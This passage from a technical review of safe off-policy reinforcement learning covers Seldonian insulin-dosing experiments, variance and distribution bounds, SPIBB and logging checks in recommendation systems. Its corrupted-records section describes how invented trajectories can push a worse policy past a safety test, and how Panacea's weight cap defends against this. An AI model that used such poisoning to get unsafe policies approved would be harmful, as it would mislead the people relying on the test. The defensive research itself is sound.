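The current policy represented a doctor who gives a range for each setting, 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF. Each day the simulation drew a pair of values at random from these ranges. Each of the 27 candidate policies drew its values from a smaller rectangle with a quarter of the area. Some of the doctor's range is dangerous for this patient, since a CR near 8.5 often causes hypoglycemia, while a CR near 10 is close to the best.

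This design avoids the enormous weights of the advertising problem. A policy makes one random choice a day, however many injections follow, so each trajectory has only one weight. The weight is 4 if the day's settings fell inside the candidate's rectangle and 0 otherwise. In the published algorithm, the estimate is the plain average over the days that fell inside. After 60 days, about 15 count toward any one candidate. To reduce the noise, the experiments also used predictions from an imperfect model of the patient, in a way that doesn't require the model to be right. The reported results without these predictions are similar but somewhat weaker.

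With so few candidates, the algorithm can test them all on the same data instead of splitting the data between the search and the safety test. It has three steps.

1. It computes an upper bound on the current policy's score for low blood sugar, where a higher score means less of it.
2. It computes a lower bound on the same score for each candidate, and keeps the candidates whose lower bound is at least as high as the current policy's upper bound.
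3. From these it returns the candidate with the highest estimated return. If there are none, it returns No Solution Found.

This takes 28 bounds, and each gets a failure rate of 0.05/28, or about 0.0018. In a large sample, the margin on each bound is about 2.9 standard errors instead of 1.6, so keeping it the same width requires about three times as much data. In exchange, the overall 5% failure rate also covers the uncertainty about the current policy, which the advertising experiments left out when they used an estimated baseline.

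### One to five months of data

Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials and compared the quasi-Seldonian algorithm with one that had no safety constraint and chose whichever of the 27 candidates had the highest estimated return. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm sometimes changed the policy after only one month of data, and by about 180 days (five months, according to the paper) it did so in every trial. An earlier version of the paper, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), reported three to six months.

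The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never returned a policy that increased low blood sugar in any of the 200 trials. If its true failure rate had been 1.5%, there would have been only about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 200 trials. This is much stronger evidence than the ten trials in the advertising simulator, at least for the larger data sets, where the algorithm changed the policy every time. With one month of data, most trials couldn't fail because the algorithm returned no policy.

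The comparison algorithm always returned a new policy, and with little data that policy often made low blood sugar worse. The algorithm's objective already penalized low readings more heavily than high ones, but with only a few weeks of data, the candidate with the highest estimate was often not the best one. A heavier penalty would not have solved this, because the algorithm sometimes returned policies that were worse even by its own objective.

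From about 75 days on, however, the comparison algorithm made low blood sugar worse in no more than about 5% of trials. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to return policies frequently at about the same time. The authors take this as a sign that the guarantee requires little extra data. It also means the safety test mattered mainly in the first 75 days or so. A rule to wait 75 days would have worked about as well for this patient, but a doctor could not have known that number in advance.

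A repeat of the experiment covered all ten adults in the simulator and four constraints, with 32 trials for each combination. The Seldonian algorithm's failure rate stayed well below 5% throughout, while the comparison algorithm failed frequently.

They stress that neither algorithm is ready for clinical use. The simulator left out physical activity, and the calculator ignored insulin still active from earlier injections. The simulation also satisfied the main assumptions by design. A computer drew the settings, so the logged probabilities were exact, and every candidate's rectangle lay within the doctor's range, so overlap was complete. A real patient's metabolism, however, may change during five months of data collection.

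A real patient would also have to accept settings that change at random every day. Overlap requires this variation, since records from a single pair of settings provide no evidence about any other pair. In this experiment, some of the random settings led to frequent hypoglycemia, so collecting the data caused some of the harm that the algorithm was supposed to prevent.

The random settings also made the baseline easier to beat. The guarantee is based on comparing the new policy with random draws from the whole range, including its dangerous end. A doctor who used the middle of the range, with CR at 9.75 and CF at 12.5, would already have been close to the best settings.

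### Harms outside the constraint

In this patient, the policies that reduced low blood sugar usually increased the time spent with high blood sugar, above 180 mg/dL. The guarantee still held, because the constraint covered only low blood sugar.

Thomas and colleagues then ran 32 trials with a constraint on the time above 180 mg/dL instead. The algorithm returned No Solution Found every time. They checked the 27 candidates, and each one either increased the time with high blood sugar or lowered the expected return, so none was an improvement. With a much worse starting range (CR from 20 to 30 and CF from 5 to 10), the algorithm reduced both high and low blood sugar, although the constraint again covered only low blood sugar. Whether an unconstrained harm gets worse therefore depends on the starting point, and the guarantee does not cover that harm.

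The algorithm doesn't protect the overall return either. It picks the safe candidate with the best estimated return, but no step in its published form checks that this return is better than the current policy's. In the main experiment, the return rose whenever the policy changed. A user who wants a guaranteed improvement has to add it as a constraint, which was used in another set of trials.

Even the stated constraint depends on how the user measures harm. The penalty for low blood sugar starts just below 108 mg/dL, whereas hypoglycemia in this study means 70 or less. The penalty for one minute is 0.04 at 100 mg/dL, 0.89 at 70, and 2.07 at 50. A policy that removed a harmless hour at 100 mg/dL but added a minute at 50 would therefore count as an improvement. This did not happen in the experiment, where time at or below 70 fell in all 200 trials. The authors also tried constraining that time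 directly, which worked but needed more data, probably because most minutes then score 0 and carry little information.

### Good averages and bad days

Since all the data come from one patient, the insulin guarantee applies to that patient, not to an average over a population as in advertising. But it still concerns an average over days. Suppose one policy leads to ten minutes of hypoglycemia every day, and another leads to none on nine days out of ten and 100 minutes on the tenth. Both average ten minutes a day, so a constraint on average time allows both or neither, although the second is probably more dangerous.

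One response is to bound the variance of the returns, which measures how much they differ from day to day. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (Chandak, Shankar and Thomas, 2021) shows that simply taking the variance of the weighted returns gives the wrong answer. On the website that showed ad B to a tenth of its visitors, a candidate policy that always shows B has a true click rate of 0.30, so the variance of its clicks is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. The weighted rewards in the log are either 0 or 10, and their variance is 2.91, because weighting corrects the average but adds variation unrelated to how visitors behave.

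The correct formula applies the weight w only once to each return G:

variance = E[wG²] − (E[wG])².

In the example, this gives 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21. To estimate the second term without bias, Chandak and colleagues split the data into halves and multiply the average from one half by the average from the other. Squaring a single average would overestimate the term on average, because squared chance errors are never negative and so don't cancel out.

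An upper bound on the variance combines an upper bound on its first term, E[wG²], with a lower bound on its second. The truncation method from the advertising work gives only lower bounds, because cutting off large values can only reduce the average. Subtracting M, the largest possible value of G², before weighting solves this. Every w(G² − M) is then zero or negative, so the long tail is on the lower side, and truncating it can only raise the average. Because the weights average 1, adding M back gives an upper bound on E[wG²].

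The method was tested on three simulated problems, including insulin dosing, with 100 trials each. The guaranteed intervals contained the true variance as often as promised but were wide. The bootstrap intervals were much narrower but in some cases missed the true variance more than 5% of the time. Unusually good days raise the variance just as unusually bad ones do, so a doctor might prefer a bound on the bad days alone.

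Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, provide this by bounding the whole distribution of returns. For any value v, they estimate the probability that the return is at most v by adding up the weights of the trajectories with returns of v or less and dividing by n,

F(v) = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × [1 if Gᵢ ≤ v, otherwise 0].

This is an ordinary weighted average, so the truncation method can bound it. The method computes bounds at several chosen values and divides δ among them. Between these values, the bounds follow because F never decreases as v rises. For example, if the data show with 95% confidence that at most 4% of days would include an hour or more of hypoglycemia, then at most 4% would include two hours or more. Together, the bounds form a band that contains the entire true curve with probability at least 1 − δ.

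The user can bound almost any summary of the returns by finding the curve within the band that gives the worst value for that summary. One such summary is the conditional value at risk, such as the average return on the worst 5% of days. All these bounds hold simultaneously at the same δ, so a doctor can look at the mean, the median and the worst days without dividing δ again.

In simulations, the resulting bound on the mean was often nearly as good as the specialized bound from the advertising work, and the bound on the variance often needed only a tenth as much data as the earlier method. But bounds that depend on rare outcomes tighten slowly, because few records show such outcomes. The published curves for the whole distribution used about 95,000 trajectories, which would be 260 years of records from one patient if each trajectory is one day, as in the 2019 experiment. A bootstrap version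 needs much less data but does not guarantee its confidence level. Chandak and colleagues evaluate given policies and leave the search for better ones to future work.

### How many of the returned policies are unsafe

The Seldonian constraint limits the share of all data sets for which an algorithm returns an unsafe policy. A deployer who has just received a policy might care more about the share of *returned* policies that are unsafe, which can be much higher.

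Suppose an algorithm receives 100 data sets and returns No Solution Found for 94 of them. For the other six it returns a policy, and five of these are unsafe. The algorithm has failed on 5 of the 100 data sets, so it satisfies the constraint at δ = 0.05, yet 83% of the policies it returned are unsafe. These numbers illustrate what the definition permits, and no one has reported such a rate in an experiment.

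In general,

share of returned policies that are unsafe ≤ δ / (share of data sets for which the algorithm returns a policy).

At δ = 0.05, if an algorithm always returns a policy, the chance that a returned policy is unsafe is at most 5%. If it returns one half of the time, the limit is 10%, and if it returns one 5% of the time or less, there is no limit. In the insulin experiment, the algorithm returned a policy in every trial with about 180 days of data, so the share of trials that returned an unsafe policy is the same as the share of returned policies that were unsafe. With one month of data it rarely returned a policy, so the constraint barely limits the chance that a returned policy was unsafe. The deployer sees only one data set, and would need simulations or another source to learn how often the algorithm returns a policy on similar data.

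A stricter safety test doesn't remove the problem. If every candidate is unsafe, as with the 100 bad candidates in the website example, every policy the algorithm returns is unsafe too, however small δ is. Bounding the share of returned policies that are unsafe therefore requires some knowledge of how often good candidates exist.

A calculator that updates itself every month adds to the problem, because the limit on the chance of at least one failure grows to kδ over k runs, as in advertising. Thomas and colleagues suggest that confidence sequences, bounds that remain valid however often the user checks them, might keep this limit at δ, but they leave this to future work.

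### Corrupted records

All these guarantees assume that the records are correct. *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) examines how many false records it takes to get a bad policy through the safety test. Ozisik and Thomas imagine an attacker who knows the data, the test and both policies, and can add k invented trajectories. They don't expect such attackers in hospitals, but they reason that a test that withstands the worst possible records will also withstand ordinary errors, such as a misread doctor's note or a faulty sensor.

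The attacker's best strategy is to add k copies of an invented trajectory with the largest possible weight and return. Ozisik and Thomas tried this on a small maze and an insulin simulator, with 1,500 genuine trajectories in each. In the insulin problem, the current policy's average return was about 0.218 and the candidate's about 0.145, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the candidate should have failed the test.

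They used Hoeffding's bound with two kinds of estimate. When the estimate divided by the sum of the weights, one invented trajectory was enough for the worse policy to pass in both problems. Its weight was so large that the other 1,500 trajectories hardly counted, and the estimate moved close to the invented return of 1. This kind of estimate already lacked a strict guarantee, because dividing by a common sum makes the weighted returns depend on one another. But it usually needs less data, so practitioners are more likely to use it.

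With ordinary importance weighting, the attack succeeded in both problems with 49 invented trajectories, or 3.2% of the data. This number follows from Hoeffding's formula. If W is the largest possible weight, n the number of genuine trajectories and k the number of invented ones, the invented trajectories add W × k/(n + k) to the average, while the margin is W × √(3.00 / (2(n + k))). W cancels, so the attack succeeds once k exceeds roughly √(1.5 × (n + k)). For n = 1,500 this gives 49. With 150,000 genuine trajectories the attacker would need about 475, or only 0.3% of the data, so the share of invented data needed to fool the test shrinks as more genuine data is collected.

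With weights this large, the bound on the genuine data is far below zero, and even an excellent policy would fail the test. Most of the 49 invented trajectories are needed just to overcome that margin, so the number is not evidence that ordinary weighting is more robust.

To compare tests, the authors define α-security. A test is secure with constant α if, whichever k trajectories the attacker adds, a worse policy has less than a δ chance of passing when the baseline is raised by α. In other words, α is an extra margin that makes up for the largest possible effect of the false records, and a smaller α is better. For Hoeffding's bound with ordinary weighting, a sufficient value is

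α = W × [ √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) − √(ln(1/δ)/(2(n + k))) + k/(n + k) ].

For the website with 10,000 records and a largest weight of 10, one false record can raise the bound by about 0.001, which hardly matters. If each record were a sequence of five visits, the largest weight would be 100,000 and one false record could raise the bound by about 10, even though no return on this scale exceeds 1. A false record has much less effect with the rectangles in the 2019 insulin experiment, because every day that counts has the same weight. The 2020 version drew the settings from distributions that make some values extremely rare, and such rare values can produce very large weights.

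The proposed remedy, an algorithm called Panacea, caps every weight at a value c. The user chooses α and an upper limit on the number of false records, and Panacea calculates the cap by solving the formula above for W. With 1,500 genuine records and α = 0.1, the cap is about 148 to protect against one false record and about 3.1 to protect against 49.

A low cap also cuts genuine weights. On the website, every record of ad B has a weight of 10. If the cap were 3.1, the estimate for the policy that always shows B would drop from 0.30 to 0.093, below the baseline of 0.21. The company could not expect this better policy to pass, however much data it collected. The lower bound remains valid, but the algorithm keeps the current policy more often.

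In the experiments, Panacea with ordinary weighting and α = 0.1 stopped the attack in both problems, even with 150 invented trajectories. With the other weighting, the insulin test withstood 64 invented trajectories at α = 0.01 and α = 0.5, but at α = 1 a single one made it fail, as it did without Panacea. The maze test with that weighting withstood the attack at all three values. With ordinary weighting, values of α above 0.1 helped much less. At α = 5, the insulin test failed after 49 invented trajectories, the same number as without Panacea. Values that large serve no purpose when returns lie between 0 and 1, since no policy could beat a baseline raised by 5.

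A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer fairly objected that the paper doesn't show how much worse the worst case is than realistic errors. A faulty insulin pump produces wrong readings, but it is unlikely to report perfect blood sugar on exactly the days with the rarest settings. The more likely danger is an error in a very small logged probability, which can create an enormous importance weight even without an attacker.

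Another referee doubted that users could supply a realistic limit on the number of false records. Ozisik and Thomas suggest using the known error rates of the software that turns notes or images into data. But these rates are averages, and Panacea's guarantee requires an upper bound on the number of false records in the specific data set being used.

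## Staying close to the current policy where data are thin: baseline bootstrapping

The algorithms for advertising and insulin dosing either return or reject a candidate policy as a whole. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposed an algorithm, SPIBB, that instead decides separately for each situation whether the records justify a change. In each situation, it optimizes among the actions that appear often in the records and copies the current policy's probabilities for those that appear rarely. In the literature on the method, "the baseline" is the current policy, and "bootstrapping" refers to copying its probabilities, not to the statistical method of resampling data.

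### Copy or optimize

SPIBB works with a finite list of situations, called states, and needs no importance weights.

1. It counts how often each action occurs in each state.
2. It builds a model of the environment from the records. If an action led from one state to another in 30 of 100 cases, the model gives that transition a probability of 0.3.
3. It marks an action as uncertain in a state if its count there is below a threshold N. The new policy must choose that action exactly as often as the current policy does.
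4. In each state, it gives the remaining probability to the well-tested action with the highest estimated value. It then re-estimates the values under the new policy and repeats this step until the policy stops changing.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate the fourth step with a state that has four actions.

| Action | Estimated value | Count | Current policy | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
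| 1 | 1 | below N | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | above N | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | above N | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | below N | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 looks best, but its estimate rests on few records, so its probability stays at 0.2. Action 1 looks worst, but its probability stays at 0.1 for the same reason. The variant in the last column may lower the probability of an uncertain action but never raise it. The safety theorem does not cover this variant, although the variant was safer than the original in most of the experiments.

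With very few records, every action is uncertain and SPIBB returns the current policy. It therefore has no need for No Solution Found.

### A promise of limited loss

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true performance is at most ζ below that of the current policy, where

ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) × √( (2/N) × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ) ) − estimated gain.

- S and A are the numbers of states and actions.
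- V is the largest absolute value that a return can have.
- γ is the discount factor. Each reward counts γ times as much as one a step earlier, so γ = 0.95 corresponds to looking about 20 steps ahead.
- The estimated gain is the improvement that the model predicts for the new policy.

The proof first bounds the model's total error for each well-tested action, which is the sum of the absolute errors in the estimated probabilities of all possible next states. With probability at least 1 − δ, this total is at most ε for all such actions at once, where ε is the square root in the formula. Errors of this size shift the estimated performance of any policy SPIBB may choose by at most 2εV/(1 − γ). The estimate for the current policy can be off by the same amount, so the estimated difference between the two policies can be off by twice as much, which gives the first term.

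Uncertain actions do not weaken the guarantee because the new policy takes them as often as the current one does. The proof merges a well-tested action and the copied actions that follow it into one compound step. The outcomes of these steps can be estimated from the records, provided that the current policy produced the records. When Laroche and colleagues used data from a random policy instead, SPIBB was no longer completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and at most 20 trajectories.

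An importance-weighted safety test guarantees that performance will not fall below the baseline, except with probability δ. SPIBB's theorem permits a loss of up to ζ, and guarantees an improvement only if the estimated gain exceeds the first term of ζ. But SPIBB's guarantee weakens much less as tasks get longer, because importance weights can multiply at every step, whereas ζ grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) if V stays fixed. SPIBB also needs no separate test set, since its error bound covers all the policies it may choose from.

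Unlike importance weighting, baseline bootstrapping assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Each state must therefore capture everything relevant about the past.

Laroche and colleagues call their bound Bayesian because they state their goal as a probability over possible environments given the data. But their proof uses an inequality about random data sets drawn from a fixed environment, so δ has the same meaning as in the advertising and insulin guarantees.

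### The proved threshold and the one used

The first test problem is a 25-cell grid with four moves. A move goes in the requested direction 75% of the time, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the far corner. The current policy's performance is 0.4 and the best possible is 0.6.

Suppose a user wants to lose at most 0.1, with δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.95. The logarithm is then 25.6. If we leave out the estimated gain, which nobody knows in advance, the required threshold is

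N = 32 × 25.6 / (0.1² × 0.05²) ≈ 33 million

records of an action in a state before the algorithm may change how often it is chosen there. For all 100 combinations of cell and move, that means at least 3.3 billion recorded steps.

In the experiments, the threshold N was 20 or less. At N = 20, the first term of ζ is 128, so the theorem guarantees only that a policy with a performance of 0.4 will lose no more than about 128. Since returns cannot be negative, the policy could never lose more than 0.4. Reducing the first term to 0.4 would take a threshold of about 2 million. Below N = 13, the theorem does not limit the model's error either, because ε exceeds 2, the largest possible total error between two sets of probabilities.

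The experiments therefore test a rule of thumb that resembles the algorithm covered by the proof. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets and measured average performance in the worst 1% of runs. An algorithm that simply optimized in the estimated model sometimes produced terrible policies, even from large data sets, because the current policy took some actions so rarely that they appeared in the data only once or twice. SPIBB performed at least as well as the current policy, with slight exceptions for low thresholds and data sets of ten trajectories.

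On randomly generated problems with 50 states and an already good current policy, SPIBB lost some performance in its worst runs. According to the paper, the theory predicts this loss. But at the threshold of 10 used there, the theorem allows a loss of over 200 on a scale from 0 to 1, so any result would be consistent with it.

### An error in the softer variant

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt, since one more record can turn an action from untouchable to freely adjustable. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes replaced it with a budget in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019). The new policy may change any action's probability, as long as in every state

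Σₐ e(s, a) × |new(a|s) − current(a|s)| ≤ B.

Here e(s, a) is an error margin that shrinks with the square root of the number of times action a was tried in state s, so changes to rarely tried actions use up the budget B faster.

They presented this variant as provably safe too, and later work repeated the claim. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) showed in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* that the proof fails. It assumes that the error margin at the next step is, on average, less than 1/γ times the margin at the current step. Suppose an action leads to one of n final states with equal probability. Each final state then receives about 1/n of the records, so its margin is about √n times as large. For γ = 0.95 the assumption allows a factor of only 1.05, but two final states already give 1.41. On the random problems from the original paper, Scholl and colleagues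 also found no case with γ above 0.6 in which the assumption held everywhere.

Nadjahi and her coauthors had a second theorem that needs no such assumption, but it requires the new policy's actions in every state to have an average estimated value at least as high as that of the current policy's actions. Their algorithms did not meet this condition, and Scholl and colleagues added it. They also repaired the theorem, which had applied Hoeffding's inequality to values calculated from the model. The inequality covers averages of independent quantities, so they replaced those values with the average of the recorded returns that followed each action.

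The corrected theorem guarantees that the loss is at most B × G/(1 − γ) with probability at least 1 − δ, where G is the largest absolute return. The proof splits the change in performance into an estimated change and an estimation error. The added condition keeps the estimated change from being negative. The budget limits the error to B × G per step, and the discounted weights of all steps sum to at most 1/(1 − γ).

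They tested the algorithms on a problem called Wet Chicken, in which a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall but must start again if it goes over. The problem has 25 positions and five actions. In one set of experiments, they tuned every algorithm for performance. Within the SPIBB family, another soft variant, which has no guarantee, did best. The corrected algorithm did slightly worse than its flawed predecessor, and the original SPIBB algorithms did worst. Methods that instead lower the estimated value of uncertain actions did better on average but worse in the worst 1% of runs.

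The tuned settings for the corrected algorithm were B = 1 and δ = 1. They permit a loss of 800 on a scale from 0 to 80 and a failure rate of 100%.

A second set of experiments used settings that make the guarantee meaningful. With B = 0.01 the loss is at most 8, so the current policy's performance of 29.5 gave a guaranteed level of 21.5, barely above the 20.7 of a boat that moves at random. The original SPIBB would need a threshold of about 2.07 million for the same tolerance, compared with the 7 used in the tuned experiments. (The paper prints 1,832,114 for δ = 0.05, but this is the value for δ = 0.95.) Scholl and colleagues left SPIBB out of this comparison because it would only have returned the current policy.

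The corrected algorithm can at least make small changes. At δ = 0.01, it can move about 11 percentage points of probability from one action to another if the data contain each action 10,000 times, and about one point if they contain each 100 times. After a million steps, its average performance in the worst 1% of runs was 32.1, or 35.4 with Maurer and Pontil's tighter inequality, while the best possible policy reaches 43.1. The bounds held in all 10,000 runs, which suggests that they are looser than necessary. The theorem also requires the returns recorded after each action to be independent, which they are not when they come from overlapping stretches of one long trajectory, as in Wet Chicken.

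An older method, DUIPI, did much better with 500,000 steps, guaranteeing 37.2 and achieving 37.7 in its worst runs. But it assumes normally distributed values and ignores correlations between their errors, so its guarantee is only approximate, like that of a quasi-Seldonian algorithm.

### Reducing the data requirement

Much of SPIBB's demand for data comes from the factor 2^S, which allows for any action leading to any state. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this factor by rewriting each transition as a series of yes-or-no questions: whether the action led to the first state, if not, whether it led to the second, and so on. This adds auxiliary states, but their number enters only through a logarithm, which becomes ln(8S²A²/δ). The algorithm doesn't change, because the rewriting takes place only in the proof.

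The table gives the counts that the two theorems require at δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.95, without the estimated gain.

| Problem | States × actions | Tolerated loss | Original theorem | Wienhöft and colleagues | Threshold used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 25 × 4 | 0.1 | 33 million | 18 million | 20 |
| Random problems | 50 × 4 | 0.1 | 56 million | 20 million | 10 |
| Wet Chicken | 25 × 5 | 8 | 2.1 million | 1.2 million | 7 |

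The advantage grows with the number of states. With 118,000 states, four actions and a tolerance of 0.1, the original theorem would require about 105 billion records per state-action pair, and the new one about 40 million. A second bound in the same paper lowers the figure for the grid to about 13 million. This bound assumes a uniform prior over the unknown probabilities, so its δ depends on a prior, unlike the δ in the other theorems.

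Wienhöft and colleagues say that such numbers remain infeasible. In their experiments, they chose a small threshold for SPIBB, calculated the resulting ζ, and found the lower threshold that gives the same ζ under the new theorem. On the grid, this reduced the threshold from 20 to 12. The algorithm then needed about half as much data to start improving on the current policy, but its guarantee was still empty, with a ζ of 128.

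Knowledge about the environment can help more. On an icy grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same in every cell. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) pools the records of all actions known to share probabilities, and removes actions that cannot be optimal whatever the probabilities are. With a threshold of 200, this reduced the data needed by a factor of 100 or more in some test problems.

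With pooling, one wrong estimate affects many states at once. In three of the five test problems, the worst runs fell below the current policy, and they fell further with pooling than without it. These losses stayed within the permitted ζ, but in a taxi problem ζ was about 2,895, so staying within it is weak evidence of safety. A higher threshold reduced the losses in the one problem where it was tested.

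### When the current policy is unknown or unsafe

SPIBB requires the action probabilities that it copies from the current policy. If that policy is a person's judgment, as in hospital records, the probabilities have to be estimated. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) estimate them in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* from the observed frequency of each action in each state. If a state never occurs in the records, the estimate gives every action the same probability, which could be dangerous if some actions are harmful.

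Estimation raises the allowed failure rate from δ to δ + 2δ′, where the user chooses δ′, and adds to the tolerated loss

2R/(1 − γ) × √( (3SA + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2n) ).

R is the largest absolute reward and n is the number of trajectories. On the grid with δ′ = 0.025, the total failure rate would be 10%, and keeping the added loss to 0.1 would take about 25 million trajectories. With 1,000 trajectories, the added loss is about 16, on a scale from 0 to 1. One step of the proof is also informal, because it applies the original theorem as if the estimated policy had produced the data, although the estimate was calculated from that data. Simão and colleagues found in their experiments that estimating the policy reduced performance only slightly, so here too the practical results are far better than the theorem guarantees.

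Copying the current policy also gives no protection if that policy is dangerous. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a "shield" that removes risky actions from both the current policy and the search for a better one. The method uses the records to calculate a range for each transition probability, assumes the worst values in these ranges, and forbids any action whose risk of reaching an unsafe state before the goal is too high. The user must say which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible.

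Shielding generally improved the results when data were scarce, in tests of 1,000 runs on each of four problems. The tests used current policies estimated from the data and thresholds of 3 to 7. In a simplified Pac-Man game, the worst 1% of runs with a shield did better than the average run without one. The shield has its own guarantee, which does not depend on SPIBB's threshold. That guarantee covers one action at a time, assumes that the safest possible actions follow, and does not count risks already taken. A policy that repeatedly takes permitted but slightly risky actions can therefore exceed the user's risk limit over a whole trajectory.

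## Systems that log their own choices: advertising, recommendation and education

When a program makes the decisions, it can store the probability of each action when it chooses. Nobody then has to estimate the current policy from its records, which is what Simão and colleagues did for SPIBB. If the program uses only recorded information, there are also no hidden confounders. News sites, search engines and teaching software therefore offer the best conditions for off-policy guarantees. Their operators can also run a new policy on real users and compare the result with the prediction.

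The bound is still only as reliable as the log, and a correct log is harder to build than it sounds. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that learns, for example, which article to put at the top of a news page. For each decision, it records the situation, the action, the action's probability and the reward. On the MSN homepage, it picked an article at random 33% of the time and otherwise followed its current policy. With 20 articles, each one that the current policy did not favor would have a 0.33/20, or about 0.017, probability of being chosen. When evaluating a policy that always chooses such an article, each record of it gets a weight of about 60, so a few wrong records can change the estimate substantially.

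### Between the choice and the log

MSN's editors sometimes lock an article in place, for example when there is breaking news, which can override the software's choice. A typical logging system then stores the article that appeared on the page, together with the probability of the article the software had picked.

Suppose a business rule on the example website forces ad B on one visitor in ten. For these visitors the software had picked A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the log pairs B with whichever probability belonged to the original pick. For the candidate that always shows B, the average weight of these records is

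0.9 × (1/0.9) + 0.1 × (1/0.1) = 2

instead of 1, so the estimate rises from 0.30 to 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 2 × 0.30 = 0.33. The sum contains a 1 for every possible action. With 20 ads, the overridden records would have an average weight of 20, and the estimate would be 0.87. A confidence bound gives no protection against this. A learning algorithm makes matters worse, since it searches for policies with high estimates and will tend to favor whatever the business rule promotes.

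Agarwal and colleagues measured the damage from several such errors on a day of MSN data. They randomly assigned 80% of the records to a training set and the rest to a test set, keeping each set in time order. They then introduced an error into the training set, learned a policy from the faulty data, and compared the policy's estimated performance on that data with its estimated performance on the correct test data. Without an introduced error, the two estimates differed by at most 5%.

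| Error in the training data | Factor between the two estimates |
|---|---|
| Clicks on the two top articles arrive before the others | 1.3 |
| 10% of actions overridden, original probabilities kept | 3.0 |
| Chosen action included among the policy's inputs | 8.7 |
| Browsing history reset to default values in 20% of records | 1.2 |
| User demographics deleted | 2.4 |

The largest factor comes from the same arithmetic as the overrides. A policy that receives the recorded action as an input can copy it, which is impossible on the live site because there is no recorded action there. In the logged data, the copying policy matches every record, so its average weight equals the number of actions.

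The last two errors arise because other programs keep changing the data. If the log stores only a reference to a visitor's browsing history, the learning algorithm may later read a version that did not exist at the time of the decision.

Agarwal and colleagues had seen all of these data collection errors in practice, but they don't report how common the errors are. They note in a footnote that such failures typically go unpublished. The 5% figure compares two offline estimates from the same log, so it shows that the estimates were consistent, not that they matched live performance.

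Rewards arrive later than the decision, often through a separate system. If the algorithm learns from whatever has arrived so far, articles that attract quick clicks look better than they are. The Decision Service therefore waits for a fixed period, ten minutes on MSN, and then counts a missing click as 0. This gives every article the same amount of time, but the bound then applies only to clicks within ten minutes.

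When clicks are never recorded, the lower bound on the candidate remains valid, since its estimate can only fall. But the baseline usually comes from the same log. If the website lost a fifth of the clicks on ad A, the baseline would appear to be 0.174 instead of 0.21, and a candidate with a true rate of 0.19 could pass the safety test. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards* (Takahashi, Maru and Shoji, 2025) corrects for such losses by using the probability that a reward is observed as well as the logged probability of the action. The software does not choose this second probability, so somebody has to estimate it, which reintroduces uncertainty that good logging was supposed to remove.

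### Checking the probabilities

The average importance weight should be 1, so it would reveal the overrides in the example, where it would be 1.1 with two ads and 2.9 with twenty. It would also reveal a policy that copies the recorded action. Comparing how often an action appears with how often the log predicts it is a weaker check. Suppose the log gives ad B a probability of 0.05 for half of the visitors and 0.15 for the other half, but the software really used 0.10 for everyone. B would appear about 10,000 times in 100,000 records, as the log predicts, so this check would miss the error.

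Li and colleagues add a test that catches this error. For a given action with logged probability p, each record counts 1/p if the action was taken and 1/(1 − p) if it was not. The average should be 2, because each of these two cases contributes 1 in expectation, but in this example it would be about 2.34.

The test still misses the case from the first section, in which the log records a probability of 0.10 for every visitor but the true probability is 0.08 for half of them and 0.12 for the rest. The errors cancel, and the average is exactly 2. Running the test separately for each group would reveal the errors, but only if the analyst knows which groups to compare.

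A more thorough method is to store the random number generator's seed with every decision, an idea Li and colleagues credit to Léon Bottou and others. Anyone can then repeat the draw with the logged probabilities and check whether it gives the same action. In the group with a true probability of 0.08, the repeated draw would give B for about 2% of visitors who in fact saw A. The check also reveals when an editor overrode the software, because the repeated draw gives the software's choice. The Decision Service derives each seed from an event identifier and an application identifier, and records which version of the policy was in use, so that engineers can reproduce every decision.

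In a project on a commercial search engine, Li and colleagues used these checks to find faults in earlier versions of their own log, and they call verification one of the most critical steps in offline evaluation. But the checks cover only the choice of action. They would miss another program altering the browsing histories for reasons unrelated to the article shown, because the average weight would stay at 1 and repeated draws from the stored probabilities would still match.

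### Systems that never randomize

Many systems always show the option with the highest score, so there is no useful probability to record. Agarwal and colleagues found this in the systems that their content recommendation service replaced. Suppose the website shows ad B to all desktop users and ad A to all phone users, and each group is half of the visitors. The weighted estimate for the candidate that always shows B is 0.15, the contribution of the desktop users. This is a valid lower bound, but the current policy earns 0.25, so the candidate will fail the safety test however much data the company collects.

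*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) finds that existing methods for evaluating ranking systems are severely biased when the logging policy always produces the same ranking in the same situation. An analyst with such a log has to replace the missing randomness with assumptions about how users behave, so any guarantee is only as reliable as those assumptions.

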